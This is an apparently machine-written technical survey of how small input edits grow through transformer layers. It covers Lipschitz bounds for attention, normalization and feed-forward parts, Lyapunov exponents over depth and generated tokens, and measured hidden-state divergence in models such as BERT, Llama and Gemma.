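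However, a large derivative applies only to very small changes. With $s = 10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output to about 5.8, a factor of 58. Moving it to 1 brings the output to just under 10, a factor of only about 10, because nearly all the weight is on the token at 10 and the average can't exceed that value. Replacing a word often changes its embedding by a large amount, so the local constant could considerably overstate the effect.

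Kim and colleagues proposed a kind of attention that scores tokens by the distance between them. If the queries and keys share a matrix, there is a finite limit, for any fixed number of tokens, on how much this attention can enlarge a small change. They used it in a character-level language model. Pretrained language models use dot-product attention, which has a finite limit only if the length of the token vectors is also limited.

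### Bounded tokens and longer texts

Normalization provides that limit. RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is its number of entries (27.7 for $d = 768$), and then applies a learned scale. LayerNorm similarly confines its outputs to an ellipsoid determined by its learned parameters. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) points out that the input to attention is normalized whether a model normalizes before each sublayer or after each addition. The only exception in the paper's experiments was the first attention layer of BERT-type models.

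The situation in the example can still occur when hidden states have bounded length. A head's query matrix maps the hidden state to fewer dimensions, from 768 to 64 in BERT, so a token's hidden state can have full length and still produce a query of zero, which spreads attention evenly over all tokens. Normalization instead limits how far apart the other tokens can lie.

If no token is longer than $R$, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

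$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert V \rVert_2 \sqrt{\lVert A \rVert_2^2\, R^4 (4n + 1) + n}$$

If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, $n + 1$ replaces $4n + 1$ in the bound. The bound grows with the square of the token vectors' length, as in the one-dimensional example, and with the square root of the number of tokens.

The $\sqrt{n}$ comes partly from the way we measure distance. Suppose every token in a text attends almost entirely to one token, and an edit moves that token by a distance of 1. Each of the $n$ outputs then also moves by about 1, so the distance over the whole sequence is about $\sqrt{n}$, even though no token has moved further than the edited one. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) instead measures the distance at whichever token has moved furthest, and its bound on attention does not contain $n$. The $\sqrt{n}$ bound therefore covers both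 the growth of a difference and its spread to other tokens. A long text can also have a small constant. If all its tokens have identical vectors and $V$ leaves vectors unchanged, the local constant is exactly 1 at any length.

Castin and colleagues calculated the local constant of individual attention layers on real text, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories. For 100 tokens with 768 entries each, the full Jacobian would have almost 6 billion elements, so the researchers avoided writing it out. Instead, they repeatedly multiplied a random vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until the vector settled on the direction that grows most.

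In pretrained BERT, the constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, whether or not tokens could attend to later ones. It grew at a similar rate in GPT-2 with random weights. Going from 6 tokens to 96 doubles the constant at this rate, but would quadruple it at the $\sqrt{n}$ rate.

In trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed. GPT-2's learned position embeddings make the typical length of its normalized tokens depend on the text length $n$, so $R$ changes too. The slower $n^{1/4}$ rate therefore does not hold for all trained language models.

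Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs to test whether the $\sqrt{n}$ rate is attainable. They placed one token vector at one point on a line and all the others at another, choosing the line to suit the matrix $A$ of one head. The constant then grew as $\sqrt{n}$. The constructed vectors were about as long as real ones for the two BERT models, but for the random GPT-2 they needed a length of about 100, compared with 27.7 for real data. The researchers fed these vectors directly into an attention layer, so it remains unclear whether any readable text would produce them.

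### How attention is distributed

Castin and colleagues' formula contains the weights, the token length and the number of tokens, but not the attention pattern. Two texts of the same length get the same bound even if a head is certain where to attend in one and undecided in the other. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound that includes the pattern:

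$$\lVert J(X) \rVert_2 \le \lVert V \rVert_2 \left( \lVert P \rVert_2 + 2 \lVert X \rVert_2^2\, \lVert A \rVert_2 \max_i \lVert M(P_i) \rVert_2 \right)$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of all token vectors, $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, and $P_i$ is its row for token $i$. The matrix $M(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top$ is the Jacobian of softmax, so its norm measures how strongly the weights respond to a small change in the scores.

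| Attention weights of one token | $\lVert M(p) \rVert_2$ |
|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even over 100 tokens | 0.01 |

The attention weights change most when a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, because a small change in the scores can then shift a lot of weight from one to the other. Attention is stable when it is concentrated or spread thinly over many tokens. The bound uses the most sensitive row, so a single token with evenly split attention is enough to raise it for the whole text.

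The table compares the bounds on the earlier example with tokens 0, 10 and −10. It also includes a bound from Specformer, an earlier method for making vision transformers more robust, and a second bound from Yudin and colleagues, which does not depend on the attention pattern.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual local constant | 67 |
| Yudin and colleagues, with attention pattern | 134 |
| Yudin and colleagues, without attention pattern | 348 |
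| Castin and colleagues | 625 |
| Specformer | 4,800 |

Even the best of these bounds is twice the true value for a head with three one-dimensional tokens. The ranking could change for very long inputs, because $\lVert X \rVert_2^2$ can grow in proportion to $n$, which is faster than $\sqrt{n}$. It did not change when Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds on 5,000 images, using a large vision transformer that splits each image into 196 patches and treats them as tokens. Their bound that includes the attention pattern was clearly the tightest.

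They then used the result in training. Their regularizer, JaSMin (short for Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization), adds a penalty to the training loss for every head in every layer. In its basic form, the penalty is the logarithm of an upper estimate of $\lVert M(P_i) \rVert_2$ for the most sensitive token:

$$\max_i \,\log\bigl( p_{(1)} (1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}) \bigr)$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in row $i$. This pushes attention away from even splits between two tokens and towards one of the stable patterns. A second form divides the estimate by a similar quantity for the $k$-th largest weight and favours attention spread evenly over at least $k$ tokens.

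Yudin and colleagues tested both forms on a vision transformer that sorts small images into 100 classes (CIFAR-100). They used two attacks: PGD, which takes several small steps in the direction that increases the model's error, and AutoAttack, which combines several stronger attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 or 4/255 of its range. The table gives accuracy in percent.

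| Training | Clean images | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.05 | 27.47 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| JaSMin, basic form | 88.83 | 32.58 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| JaSMin, second form with $k = 10$ | 91.08 | 30.29 | 15.47 | 2.45 |

The local constant of the whole network, excluding the first step that turns patches into vectors, also fell considerably. The gain in robustness was modest, and even the better model misclassified more than 96% of images under AutoAttack. On a second set of images, Imagenette, the second form with $k = 30$ raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.86% to 10.62%, but accuracy under a simpler one-step attack fell from 70.12% to 68.67%. Saturated attention can also weaken the gradients that PGD follows, so part of the gain under PGD may have come from the attack finding fewer of the damaging changes that exist.

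All these tests used vision models, whose inputs an attacker can change by tiny amounts, while text can only be changed by whole tokens. The second form of JaSMin doesn't carry over directly to GPT-type models because the first few tokens have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to, which makes the penalty infinite. The basic form doesn't have this problem, but Yudin and colleagues did not try it on language.

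### The feed-forward network

The feed-forward network is simpler, because it can't spread a difference to other positions. Luo and colleagues give the constants of its parts. For a matrix multiplication, it is the largest singular value of the matrix. For the nonlinear function between the two matrices, it is 1 for ReLU, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU, the function in BERT and GPT-2. When one function follows another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of their constants, which gives

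$$\mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{FFN}) \le 1.13\, \lVert W_{\text{out}} \rVert_2\, \lVert W_{\text{in}} \rVert_2$$

for a network with GELU. The product can be much too high. Suppose the first matrix multiplies one coordinate by 10 and leaves a second unchanged, and the second matrix does the reverse. The product of their norms is 100, but no change grows by more than a factor of 10, because the direction that the first matrix enlarges is not the one that the second enlarges.

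Llama and Qwen models use a gated feed-forward network, which multiplies two functions of the input. This product gets steeper as the input grows. As with attention, the network therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, but normalizing the input makes a bound possible.

### Normalization and residual addition

Normalization keeps the inputs to the other parts within limits, but it can enlarge differences itself. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) works out the Jacobian of LayerNorm before the learned scale:

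$$J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left( I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{1}{d\,\sigma^2}\, x_c x_c^\top \right), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert x_c \rVert^2}{d} + \varepsilon}$$

where $x_c$ is the vector minus its mean, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The two subtracted terms remove any change that shifts all entries equally and almost all of any change that only makes the centered vector longer or shorter. LayerNorm divides every other change by $\sigma$, which is essentially the standard deviation of the entries. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, differences grow tenfold, and if it is 10, they shrink tenfold. The largest possible factor is $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or about 316 for the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, though a hidden state would have to be almost constant across its entries to reach it.

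In most current models, each sublayer adds its output to an unnormalized residual stream. The addition lets the original difference through with a factor of 1, and the sublayer contributes its own response. If $L$ is the constant of the sublayer on normalized inputs, the growth factor near a given input is at most about

$$1 + \frac{L}{\sigma}$$

With $L = 20$, this upper limit is 3 when $\sigma$ is 10 and 1.2 when $\sigma$ is 100. When $L/\sigma$ is below 1, the sublayer's response is too small to cancel the whole difference, so there is also a lower limit of $1 - L/\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 100, a sublayer can shrink a small difference by at most 20%.

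*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) derives the same dependence on $1/\sigma$ for the combined update of an attention and a feed-forward sublayer, though the relation is only approximate because attention changes the stream before the feed-forward network processes it. For a whole text, the token with the smallest $\sigma$ sets the limit, so an average over tokens can hide a sensitive one.

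The residual stream grows with depth, which would make late layers respond less to differences if $L$ stayed the same. But the matrices that write into the stream also grow, which offsets much of this effect.

BERT normalizes after each addition, so the direct path also passes through the normalizer. A larger update makes the sum respond more strongly to a change, but it also makes the sum longer, and normalization divides by that length. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) shows that, for a layer of this type, the norm of the Jacobian stays bounded even as the update grows without limit, provided the update is not zero at any token.

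Once we have a bound for every part of a block, we can bound the whole block, then multiply the block bounds to bound the whole model. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) does this to show that a language model on bounded inputs has a finite constant, which is much weaker than showing that the constant is small.

### The ceiling and a typical edit

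The results of Castin and colleagues and of Yudin and colleagues give a ceiling on what a layer can do to a difference. Most differences stay far below it. A text of 50 tokens with 768 entries each has 38,400 input directions. Suppose a layer enlarges one of them by a factor of 67 and leaves the length of a change in any of the others as it was. The layer's local constant is 67. For a change in a random direction, the typical growth factor is the root mean square of all the factors:

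$$\sqrt{\frac{67^2 + 38{,}399}{38{,}400}} \approx 1.06$$

The typical difference grows by 6%. Real layers scale many directions by different factors, and real edits don't point in random directions. Castin and colleagues measured the Jacobian at points taken from real text, but they measured growth in the worst direction, not how much the change from a typo or synonym would grow.

The example also suggests how an attacker could do much more damage than noise. If a tenth of a change's length lies along the sensitive direction, the growth factor is

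$$\sqrt{0.1^2 \times 67^2 + 0.99} \approx 6.8$$

Two edits that move the embeddings equally far could therefore cause changes that differ more than sixfold in size after a single layer, and an attacker can search for the edit that causes the larger change.

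## How changes compound over many layers

Each layer works on the output of the one before, so growth factors multiply with depth. If each layer of a 32-layer model could enlarge a small change by a factor of at most 3, the whole model could enlarge it by a factor of at most $3^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. The growth factors that actually occur matter far more than this bound, which rules out almost nothing. At an average factor of 1.05 per layer, a difference grows to 4.8 times its original size over the 32 layers, while at 0.95 it shrinks to 0.19 times its original size.

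The bound is loose because the direction that one layer enlarges most may not be the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. The product for the two matrices of a feed-forward network is loose for the same reason. If the odd-numbered layers tripled one coordinate of a change and divided another by three, and the even-numbered layers did the reverse, each layer would have a worst-case factor of 3, but every change would be back to its original size after 32 layers.

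### A growth rate per layer

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent turns total growth into an average rate. Over a depth of $L$ layers, with a distance $d_0$ between the two runs at the start and $d_L$ at the end, it is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{L} \ln \frac{d_L}{d_0}$$

A positive exponent means that the runs separate, and a negative one means that they converge.

| Average factor per layer | Growth over 32 layers | Exponent |
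|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 1.10 |
| 1.05 | 4.8 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | −0.051 |

The average here is geometric, so a layer that doubles a difference and another that halves it cancel out, giving an average factor of 1. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 would be 1.25.

Lyapunov exponents come from the study of systems that repeat the same step indefinitely, where the growth rate of a small change usually settles to a limit. A transformer has only a few dozen layers, each with its own weights, so its exponent depends on the input, the direction of the change, the last layer included and the measure of distance. In Llama-3.2-1B, hidden states become a hundred times longer over the 16 layers. If the Euclidean distance between two hidden states grew by the same factor, its exponent would be 0.29 per layer, while the exponent for the relative distance would be zero.

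Some papers track an actual pair of runs, while others compute the largest singular value of the Jacobian of the whole stack, which gives the highest exponent that any very small change could have. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) takes the second approach for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. It also computes the largest singular value of each layer separately, so its results show how much the bound obtained by multiplying the per-layer values overestimates the value for the whole stack.

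In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, the exponent of the whole stack rose from 0.45 before training to 0.58 after it. The small change that grew most therefore grew about 220-fold in the untrained model and about 1,000-fold in the trained one. Multiplying together each layer's maximum growth would have given roughly 30,000 before training and $5 \times 10^{13}$ after. Training made the individual layers much more sensitive, but the direction that one layer enlarged most increasingly differed from the direction to which the next layer was most sensitive. Pythia-70M showed the same pattern.

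Much of the thousandfold growth reflects growth in the hidden states themselves. Farid's figures imply that their length increased by a factor of a few hundred over the same 12 layers. Relative to that length, even the most sensitive change may have grown only about fourfold, though the published figures are rounded and consistent with a wide range of values. Farid used eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens, and he leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

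### Order and chaos in random networks

A theory of growth over depth existed before transformers did. It concerns wide, fully connected networks whose weights are still random, and Farid traces its modern form to work by Poole and colleagues and by Schoenholz and colleagues in 2016. Each layer computes

$$z^{(\ell+1)} = W \phi(z^{(\ell)}) + b$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and $W$ and $b$ are random. If the layer has $N$ neurons, each weight has variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. In a very wide layer, the entries of $z$ follow a bell curve, and only its variance $K$ changes from layer to layer:

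$$K^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(z)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the biases. For many choices of weights, this variance settles at a fixed value after some layers.

Now change the input slightly. A small change in one entry of $z$ passes through $\phi$ multiplied by the slope $\phi'$ at that point. The next layer adds up $N$ of these changes with random weights, so the mean squared difference between the two runs is multiplied by

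$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(z)^2\right]$$

Each layer multiplies the distance itself by $\sqrt{\chi}$, so its exponent is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\chi$. For example, if $\sigma_w^2$ is 1.5 and the average squared slope is 0.6, then $\chi$ is 0.9, and a small distance shrinks to 0.19 of its original size over 32 layers. With an average squared slope of 0.8, $\chi$ is 1.2 and the distance grows about 18-fold, as long as it stays small. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and almost 0 far from it. Larger weights multiply every difference by more, but they also push entries into the flat part of the curve, which shrinks differences.

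When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and the hidden states of different inputs become more alike with every layer until they are hard to tell apart at the last one. When $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and the hidden states of nearly identical inputs end up far apart.

Either phase makes a deep network hard to train. During training, gradients pass back through the same layers, and in a wide random network their mean square is also multiplied by about $\chi$ per layer, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In the ordered phase, a difference between inputs fades substantially over about $1/|\ln\chi|$ layers, which is 9 layers at $\chi = 0.9$ and 99 at $\chi = 0.99$. A very deep network therefore has to start near $\chi = 1$, the boundary physicists call the edge of chaos.

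In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) tested whether this starting point still matters after training. They built networks in which a fraction of the neurons used tanh, which makes the variance decay with depth, and the rest used Swish, which makes it grow. They calculated the fraction at which the two effects balance. After training on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of items of clothing, networks near that fraction did best on new images.

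The theory leaves out attention and residual addition, which both affect how differences grow across layers. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites earlier work showing that residual connections slow this growth or decay from exponential to polynomial. For instance, if a difference grows in proportion to depth, its exponent falls towards zero as layers are added, even though the difference keeps growing.

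### Transformers before training

Attention also affects a second distance, the one between the tokens of a single text. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives every token the same average, which removes the differences between them. Stacking many such layers with random weights can make the tokens' vectors nearly parallel, a state known as rank collapse. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* shows that rank collapse hinders training.

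Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, extended the analysis to whole transformers with random weights. They treat tokens as interacting particles and each layer as one step in time. They start with every pair of tokens equally far apart, so simple equations can describe how the geometry changes from layer to layer. Without feed-forward layers, the arrangement collapses. They use the equations to derive necessary and sufficient conditions on the initial settings for a deep transformer to be trainable. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, used a related theory to choose initial weights that keep outputs and gradients at a constant size, and trained transformers with 1,000 layers.

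These results describe how the tokens within a text change with depth, but they do not directly give the distance between a clean run and an edited run. The tokens of the clean text could all collapse onto one direction while those of the edited text collapse onto another. The distance between tokens and the distance between runs are related because attention acts on both, but measuring one cannot replace measuring the other.

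The equations also may not hold after training. They rely on averages over random matrices that have no preferred directions and are independent of the matrices in other layers. Training gives the matrices preferred directions and makes them depend on each other, because it adjusts the layers together so that later layers can use the outputs of earlier ones.

Farid compared how closely token vectors align in trained and untrained versions of GPT-2. He scaled each token's vector to length 1, averaged the vectors over the text and took the length of the average, which is 1 if all tokens point the same way and near 0 if their directions cancel. With random weights, this length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the 12 layers, much as the theory of interacting tokens predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. A few large coordinates shared by all tokens would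 also produce such high values, so the tokens haven't necessarily become indistinguishable.

*Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang et al., 2025) offers a possible reason why trained models avoid collapse. In the models trained for the paper, the attention matrices had larger eigenvalues towards the last layers, whereas some theories of token clustering assume that all layers share the same weights. In a simulation of 40 three-dimensional tokens passing through attention alone, clusters formed when the weights stayed constant but not when their size increased faster than linearly with depth. This shows that growing weights can prevent clustering, but the simulation is too simple to show that they do so in a large model.

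### Growth inside a trained model

*Chaos in reason*, dated July 2026, examines trained weights directly. Jaca and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, and repeated the layer-by-layer analysis on Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct. They added a random vector of fixed length, usually 0.00035 or 0.0004, to a prompt's embeddings instead of editing its text. This let them control the size of the change, which is impossible with a typo or synonym.

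They first computed the Jacobian of each part of a layer. For the feed-forward network, the largest singular value was above 1 in every layer. They also calculated the average squared growth of a change in a random direction:

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{1}{D} \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. It was above 1 everywhere except in the first few layers and rose towards the end of the network. The feed-forward network therefore enlarges most small changes that reach it, and not just changes in a few unlucky directions. A simple formula that uses only the size of the weight matrices and the typical activations came close to the measured values in nearly all layers.

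A change to the input alters both the vectors that an attention head copies and the weights it gives them, and Jaca and colleagues separated these two effects. With the weights held fixed, no token's output can change by more than the largest change among the input tokens multiplied by the norm of the combined value and output matrix, so any growth beyond that must come from the weights. The weights would stop responding if every head attended to a single token, but their entropy, a measure of how widely they spread, fluctuated between 40% and 80% of its maximum, so this source of growth remained. The largest singular value for attention over the entire sequence was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

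The analysis of normalization and residual addition uses algebra rather than measured growth factors. RMSNorm affects a small change much as LayerNorm does, but it divides by the root mean square of the hidden state's entries instead of their standard deviation. Jaca and colleagues call this folding, in contrast to the stretching by attention and the feed-forward network, although the division shrinks differences only where the divisor is greater than 1.

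The residual addition carries the original change forward, including the part that normalization removed from the sublayer's input. The addition alone doesn't guarantee stability, because the resulting change in the sublayer's output can either add to the original change or cancel part of it. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists residual connections among the parts that promote stability.

Jaca and colleagues then followed a small but finite change at one token through complete layers. Its length rose quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and fell in the last layers. They suggest that the model mixes in context in the middle and settles on a next token at the end, but they did not test this interpretation. The results again show that the separate maxima for attention and the feed-forward network determine little about how much an actual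 change grows. Both could enlarge some change in every layer, yet the difference the researchers followed stopped growing well before the end.

In this experiment, the paper found that the difference in the middle layers scales with the size of the initial change with an exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the initial change doubles the later difference, so a straight-line approximation works at these sizes. Readers could mistake this figure for a Lyapunov exponent, but a Lyapunov exponent of 0.993 per layer would mean that the difference grew by a factor of 2.7 at every layer. The paper reports no Lyapunov exponent over depth. A straight line that fits a change of 0.0004 also may not fit the much larger jump from one word to another.

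### Exponents for single inputs and tokens

An exponent can also describe a single input or token rather than a whole model. Farid recounts that in 2023 Storm and colleagues computed finite-time exponents over depth for fully connected classifiers and mapped them across the input space. Large exponents formed ridges that separated the classes. This makes sense for a network that gives confident answers on both sides of a boundary, because a small step across the boundary has to produce a large difference in the output. The result offers some support for the idea that sensitivity identifies inputs at risk. However, these exponents describe the most sensitive direction at a point, so calculating one requires the Jacobian, and a single pair of runs may not reveal it. The networks also took continuous inputs, which can approach a boundary gradually, whereas text changes by whole tokens.

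Tong and colleagues used exponents to ask which earlier words a prediction is sensitive to. Their neural-ODE transformer replaces the usual stack of separate layers with weights that change continuously with depth, so differential equations describe how hidden states move. On web text it predicted about as well as ordinary GPT-type models of the same size. A full set of exponents was out of reach, because a text of 1,000 tokens with 768 entries each has 768,000 coordinates. Instead, they followed one pair of tokens at a time:

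$$\dot Y_{ij}(t) = J_{ij}(t)\, Y_{ij}(t), \qquad Y_{ij}(0) = I$$

Here $t$ is depth, $J_{ij}$ is the Jacobian that links input token $i$ to output token $j$, and the growth of $Y_{ij}$ gives the exponent for that pair. In a passage about the band BIGBANG, where the next word was "its", the method highlighted the band's name.

The equation includes only the direct link between two tokens. In a real transformer, a change can go from token $i$ to a third token in one layer and then to token $j$ in a later one. A complete calculation would add up all such routes. Tong and colleagues showed highlighted passages rather than numerical exponents, and they did not test whether changing a highlighted word alters the prediction more than changing other words.

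### From one generated token to the next

When a model writes text, it runs all its layers once for each new token and then adds that token to its input. A difference can therefore grow from token to token as well as from layer to layer, and a growth rate per token is not comparable with one per layer. Growth from token to token can occur in a model that reasons at length before answering, but not in a classifier that reads a sentence and returns a label.

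Jaca and colleagues measured how the difference between hidden states grew over generated tokens in the DeepSeek model. They always took the most probable token, so chance played no part. In about 90% of the pairs, the original and perturbed runs produced identical text at first. The hidden states still differed during this time, but the difference sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. When the two runs eventually chose different tokens, they began continuing different texts, and the distance between their hidden states jumped until it could grow no further.

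They regard this as a sign of chaos, but chaos is defined by exponential growth, which generally fitted the distances poorly. They conclude that one cannot estimate a reliable Lyapunov exponent from such jumps and propose counting the tokens until the runs first differ. A jump also doesn't require much prior growth, because a tiny difference can decide between two candidate tokens with almost equal scores.

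Whether and when the runs separated depended on how far back the model could attend. With a window of one token, they never separated, because nothing could carry the difference forward. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With medium windows, they stayed together because identical tokens filled the window and pushed the altered prompt out of reach before the difference had any effect. With long windows, they separated, but later than with very short ones.

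Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided the jumps by feeding back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, instead of a chosen token. The prompt stayed fixed and each new average replaced the last one, so the system repeated the same step and its exponents had their usual meaning. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, temperature and a vector added to the hidden states could move the loop between repeating text and chaos with positive finite-time exponents. In the smallest model, regrouping the computations into different batches, which alters the rounding, changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Jones stresses that ordinary generation, with its growing context, is a different system, and Farid lists the exponent of ordinary generation among the quantities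 that nobody has yet measured.

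## What has been measured, layer by layer, in pretrained models

Several groups have measured how edits such as typos affect particular trained models, which can't be determined from worst-case bounds or theories of random networks. They ran models on clean and edited text and compared the hidden states after every layer. In most of the models they tested, the hidden states differ more in late layers than in early ones. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Google's Gemma-2-9B, the difference is largest near the input and then shrinks.

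### BERT and its relatives

Conti and colleagues followed very mild edits through a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned to classify IMDb film reviews. In each of 500 reviews, they looked for the five tokens with the closest neighbours in the embedding table and replaced each token with its nearest neighbour. They measured the Euclidean distance between the hidden states of the original and edited reviews after each layer. The average distance increased with depth until the last layer, where it fell. It also varied more between reviews in deeper layers. Because the distance covers the whole review, some of the increase may come from the edits' effects spreading to other tokens.

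They attribute the fall at the end to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to the classification task. This is plausible because training a classifier pulls the final vectors of all positive reviews together, and swapping a comma for a similar token leaves a positive review positive. Most of the tokens they replaced were punctuation marks and numbers, so their profile describes edits that would rarely change an answer.

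The hidden states also stop resembling the words they started from. Conti and colleagues traced the word "ashamed" in one review and listed the vocabulary embeddings closest to its hidden state. "Ashamed" was the closest up to layer 9. From layer 10 the closest was a separator token marking the end of the text, and by layer 11 none of the five closest tokens were related to shame. Distances in late layers therefore compare vectors that no longer mainly encode the word at that position.

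An earlier study, *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (Alleman, Mamou and colleagues, 2021), used a measure that avoids some of these problems. They rearranged the words of sentences, then put the hidden states back in the original word order so that each word was compared with itself. They standardized every coordinate and divided the distance by the square root of the number of entries. On this scale, a value near 1.41 means the edited run is about as far from the clean one as an independent random draw would be.

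When single words were shuffled, BERT's hidden states for the original and shuffled sentences diverged in the early layers. When the shuffled blocks were longer, up to seven words, most words kept their usual neighbours and the hidden states diverged in deeper layers. The depth at which divergence appears therefore depends on what the edit disrupts, since early layers combine nearby words and later ones draw on more distant context.

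In another experiment, Alleman and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words. The divergence was larger if the words belonged to different phrases, and it increased with the distance between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. This effect was stronger in deeper layers. The attention weights changed little in early layers and progressively more in later ones, which accounted for only part of the effect. The rest presumably came from differences that earlier layers had passed on.

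The general pattern also held for RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and XLNet, and for two other measures. When the models had random weights, the distance was the same at every layer and for every kind of swap, so the profiles result from training rather than from the architecture alone.

In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) tested which layers of BERT, GPT-2 and Google's T5 lose the most information useful for the task when the input text is edited. All three models were fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier on hidden states from clean text, then measured how much accuracy it lost on hidden states from edited text. According to the paper's text, the later layers lost the most in BERT, although a figure caption adds the initial layers. The initial layers were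 also strongly affected in GPT-2, as were some middle layers in T5.

These results cannot confirm or contradict a profile of hidden-state distance across layers, because a large change in a hidden state may have no effect on the classifier's output, while a small change in a direction the classifier uses can alter it. The paper reports CKA for each layer, but uses it to compare the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, not clean and edited text.

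Neerudu and colleagues tried eight kinds of edits and found that changing characters lowered performance the most overall, followed by deleting nouns and verbs. On a paraphrase-detection task, replacing characters at a rate of 10% left BERT with 43% of its original score, T5 with 65% and GPT-2 with 97%. They conclude that GPT-2 is the most robust of the three, but its scores on clean text were lower than BERT's on every task, which left them less room to fall.

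### Two shapes in models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters

The most detailed profiles of newer models come from Labiosa and colleagues, who tested Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, with six kinds of random noise. Their measure, LRD, is the cosine distance between the token-averaged hidden states of the clean and noisy runs.

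They sort the models into two groups. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, divergence is large at the embeddings and in the early layers, then partly shrinks in later layers, a pattern they call spike-and-suppress. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, divergence starts small and grows towards the output, a pattern they call late accumulation. The table gives the models' recovery rates, the share of the initial divergence that is gone by the last layer.

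| Edit and rate | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, 5% of characters | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Scanning errors, 5% of characters | 60.0% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Whitespace, 10% of characters | 43.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Letter case, 10% of characters | 47.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech-like spellings, 10% of characters | 34.5% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
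| Homophones, 20% of words | 56.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 39.8% |

The two groups are far apart except on homophones, where even the late-accumulation models show recovery of 35% to 40%.

However, these numbers don't look like averages of the formula. Growing divergence should make such averages negative. Also, all 24 values for the first four models are multiples of 0.5%, and all six for Qwen are multiples of 0.2%, a pattern expected from counting questions rather than averaging a continuous quantity. Labiosa and colleagues used 200 questions for Llama-3 and Gemma-2, where one question is 0.5%, and 500 for Qwen, where one question is 0.2%. They also report 500 for Phi-3.5 and Mistral, but those models' values fit the pattern only if they come from 200 questions.

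The rates may therefore show the share of questions that recovered by some criterion, not the share of the divergence that disappeared. Phi-3.5's 39.5% for typos would then mean 79 questions out of 200. This would also explain why no value is negative. It might explain the homophone results too. If the procedure found nothing to replace in some questions, those questions would have no divergence at any layer and could be counted as recovered.

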